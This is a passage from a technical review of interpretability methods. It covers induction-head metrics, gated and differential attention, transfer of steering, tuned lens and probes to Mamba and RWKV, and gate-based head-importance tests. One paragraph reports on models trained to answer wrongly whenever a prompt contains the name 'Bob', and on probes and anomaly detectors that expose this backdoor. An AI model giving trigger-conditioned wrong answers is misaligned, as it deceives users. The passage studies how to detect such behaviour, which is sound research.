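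| Model | Parameters | Rank correlation between ρ and induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | −0.74 | Lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

A low ρ is good enough for shortlisting possible induction heads, though in Mistral the shortlist would include almost a third of the heads. Bento concludes that a low ρ is necessary for induction but not sufficient. It is clearly not sufficient, since many low-ρ heads are not induction heads. But the evidence does not establish that it is necessary, because it is a correlation in four models that all use softmax and RoPE.

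Without RoPE, ρ cannot distinguish between heads. R(Δ) is the identity matrix at every distance, so P(Δ) is zero and every head has a ρ of exactly 0. A researcher who took a low ρ as a sign of induction would classify every head as an induction head. This problem affects FoX models without RoPE and gated linear models without added rotations.

In a FoX model that keeps RoPE, ρ can still be calculated, but it no longer measures all of a head's sensitivity to position because the forget gate has its own weights, separate from W_Q and W_K. A head with ρ near 0 and gates around 0.5 matches content regardless of RoPE, but can only find matches a few positions back. A search for long-range induction heads would therefore have to select heads with both a low ρ and gates close to 1, and measuring the gates requires running the model on text.

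The formula for ρ doesn't involve output gates, so ρ can be calculated for gated models that use RoPE, such as those of Qiu and colleagues. It would indicate which heads could perform induction if their gates were open. A differential head has two values of ρ, one for each map. If the noise-cancelling account is right, only the first map needs to match content. Nobody seems to have tested ρ on either design.

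Searching the weights for an entire induction circuit also relies on an earlier head supplying the previous token. If token shift or a short convolution supplies it instead, a search for connections between pairs of heads would find no circuit, even in a model that copies well.

### Transfer to recurrent models

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three transformer interpretability methods on the recurrent architectures Mamba and RWKV, and compared the results with those from transformers of similar size. Their paper, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, is the most direct test of whether transformer methods carry over.

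The first method was steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream to make a behaviour more or less likely. The vector is the average difference between the model's activations on examples with and without the behaviour. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.20 in a transformer trained on the same data. Steering had little effect on some behaviours, such as sycophancy, in either model. Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent state directly. This worked too, but steering the residual stream and the state together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because a change to the residual stream already alters the state.

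The second method, the tuned lens, trains a small linear map at each layer to extract the model's current prediction of the next token. In Mamba and RWKV, these predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers.

For the third, they used models trained to give wrong answers whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the hidden states from easy questions without "Bob", then tested them on hard questions with "Bob". A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes based on logistic regression scored 0.76 in Mamba and 0.69 in the transformer, so both models still represented the right answer when their output was wrong. A related method for detecting unusual internal activity scored slightly lower in Mamba (0.79) than in the transformer (0.84).

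These results are encouraging, but they cover only steering, lenses and probes. These methods work on the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV also have, and don't depend on how a layer moves information between positions. They should therefore also work with output gates, forget gates and differential attention. Paulo and colleagues note that they did not test methods for finding circuits, which include most of the methods for analysing heads.

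Other studies partly fill this gap. Sharma and colleagues' patching experiments in Mamba are a step towards circuit analysis. *MambaLRP* (2024) adapts relevance propagation to Mamba, tracing a prediction back through the layers and dividing it among the input tokens. *LaTIM* (2025) measures how much each token contributes to each later one in both versions of Mamba, and suggests that its method could be adapted to DeltaNet. Neither method identifies the functions of heads. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) applies probes and induction-head analysis to multi-head latent attention, a softmax variant that stores keys and values in compressed form.

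Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats whether analysis methods transfer beyond transformers as an open question. Its list of unsolved problems includes how recurrent states store information and how to trace causal effects through repeated state updates.

### Whether gate values explain anything

Output gate values are easy to collect and lie between 0 and 1, but like attention weights, they describe one step of the computation and not its effect on the answer. A head's gate values therefore don't reliably show how much the head matters at a given token.

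*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) shows how wrong such a reading can be in a very different kind of model, one that detects pain in photographs of sheep's faces and uses attention to connect the image to written clinical signs. The gate stayed open, the attention maps were well organised and the explanations were fluent. Yet removing the attention path lowered the model's score by only 0.010, from 0.578 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct labels. The path may have been redundant rather than meaningless, but neither could be inferred from the open gate.

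The opposite error is possible too. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) measures a head's importance by attaching a gate to it and calculating how fast the loss changes with the gate:

S = ∂L / ∂g

A negative S means that the head reduces the loss. Closing a gate that is already part of the model changes the loss by roughly −gS. If a head has a gate of 0.9 and an S of −0.01, closing the gate raises the loss by about 0.009. If another has a gate of 0.1 and an S of −0.5, closing it raises the loss by about 0.05, so the second head matters more even though its gate is nearly closed. This estimate uses only the slope at the current gate value, so large changes need a direct test.

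*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) provides a template for that test. It adds gates to a trained model, keeps them all at 1, and sets those of a single head to 0 to measure the effect on the model's decision. In a model with learned gates, the other gates should instead keep the values they normally have for that text. When the average gate is about 0.12, setting them all to 1 would multiply typical outputs by about eight and put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

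*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) also adds gates to trained models, but with learned values. It sorts heads by whether they help, interfere with or don't affect next-token prediction. It reports that a head's role often depends on which other heads are active, so closing one gate at a time could miss heads that matter only in combination.

For an induction head, the most informative test would separate the gate's average level from its response to the text. A researcher could first fix the gate at its average over many tokens, which leaves the attention map and what the head retrieves unchanged. If the log-probability of repeated tokens stays the same, the gate's variation does not explain copying, even if it correlates with the repetitions. If the log-probability falls, the next step is to swap gate values between tokens that repeat and tokens that don't. Running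 the same tests on other heads in the layer would show whether the effect is specific to this head.
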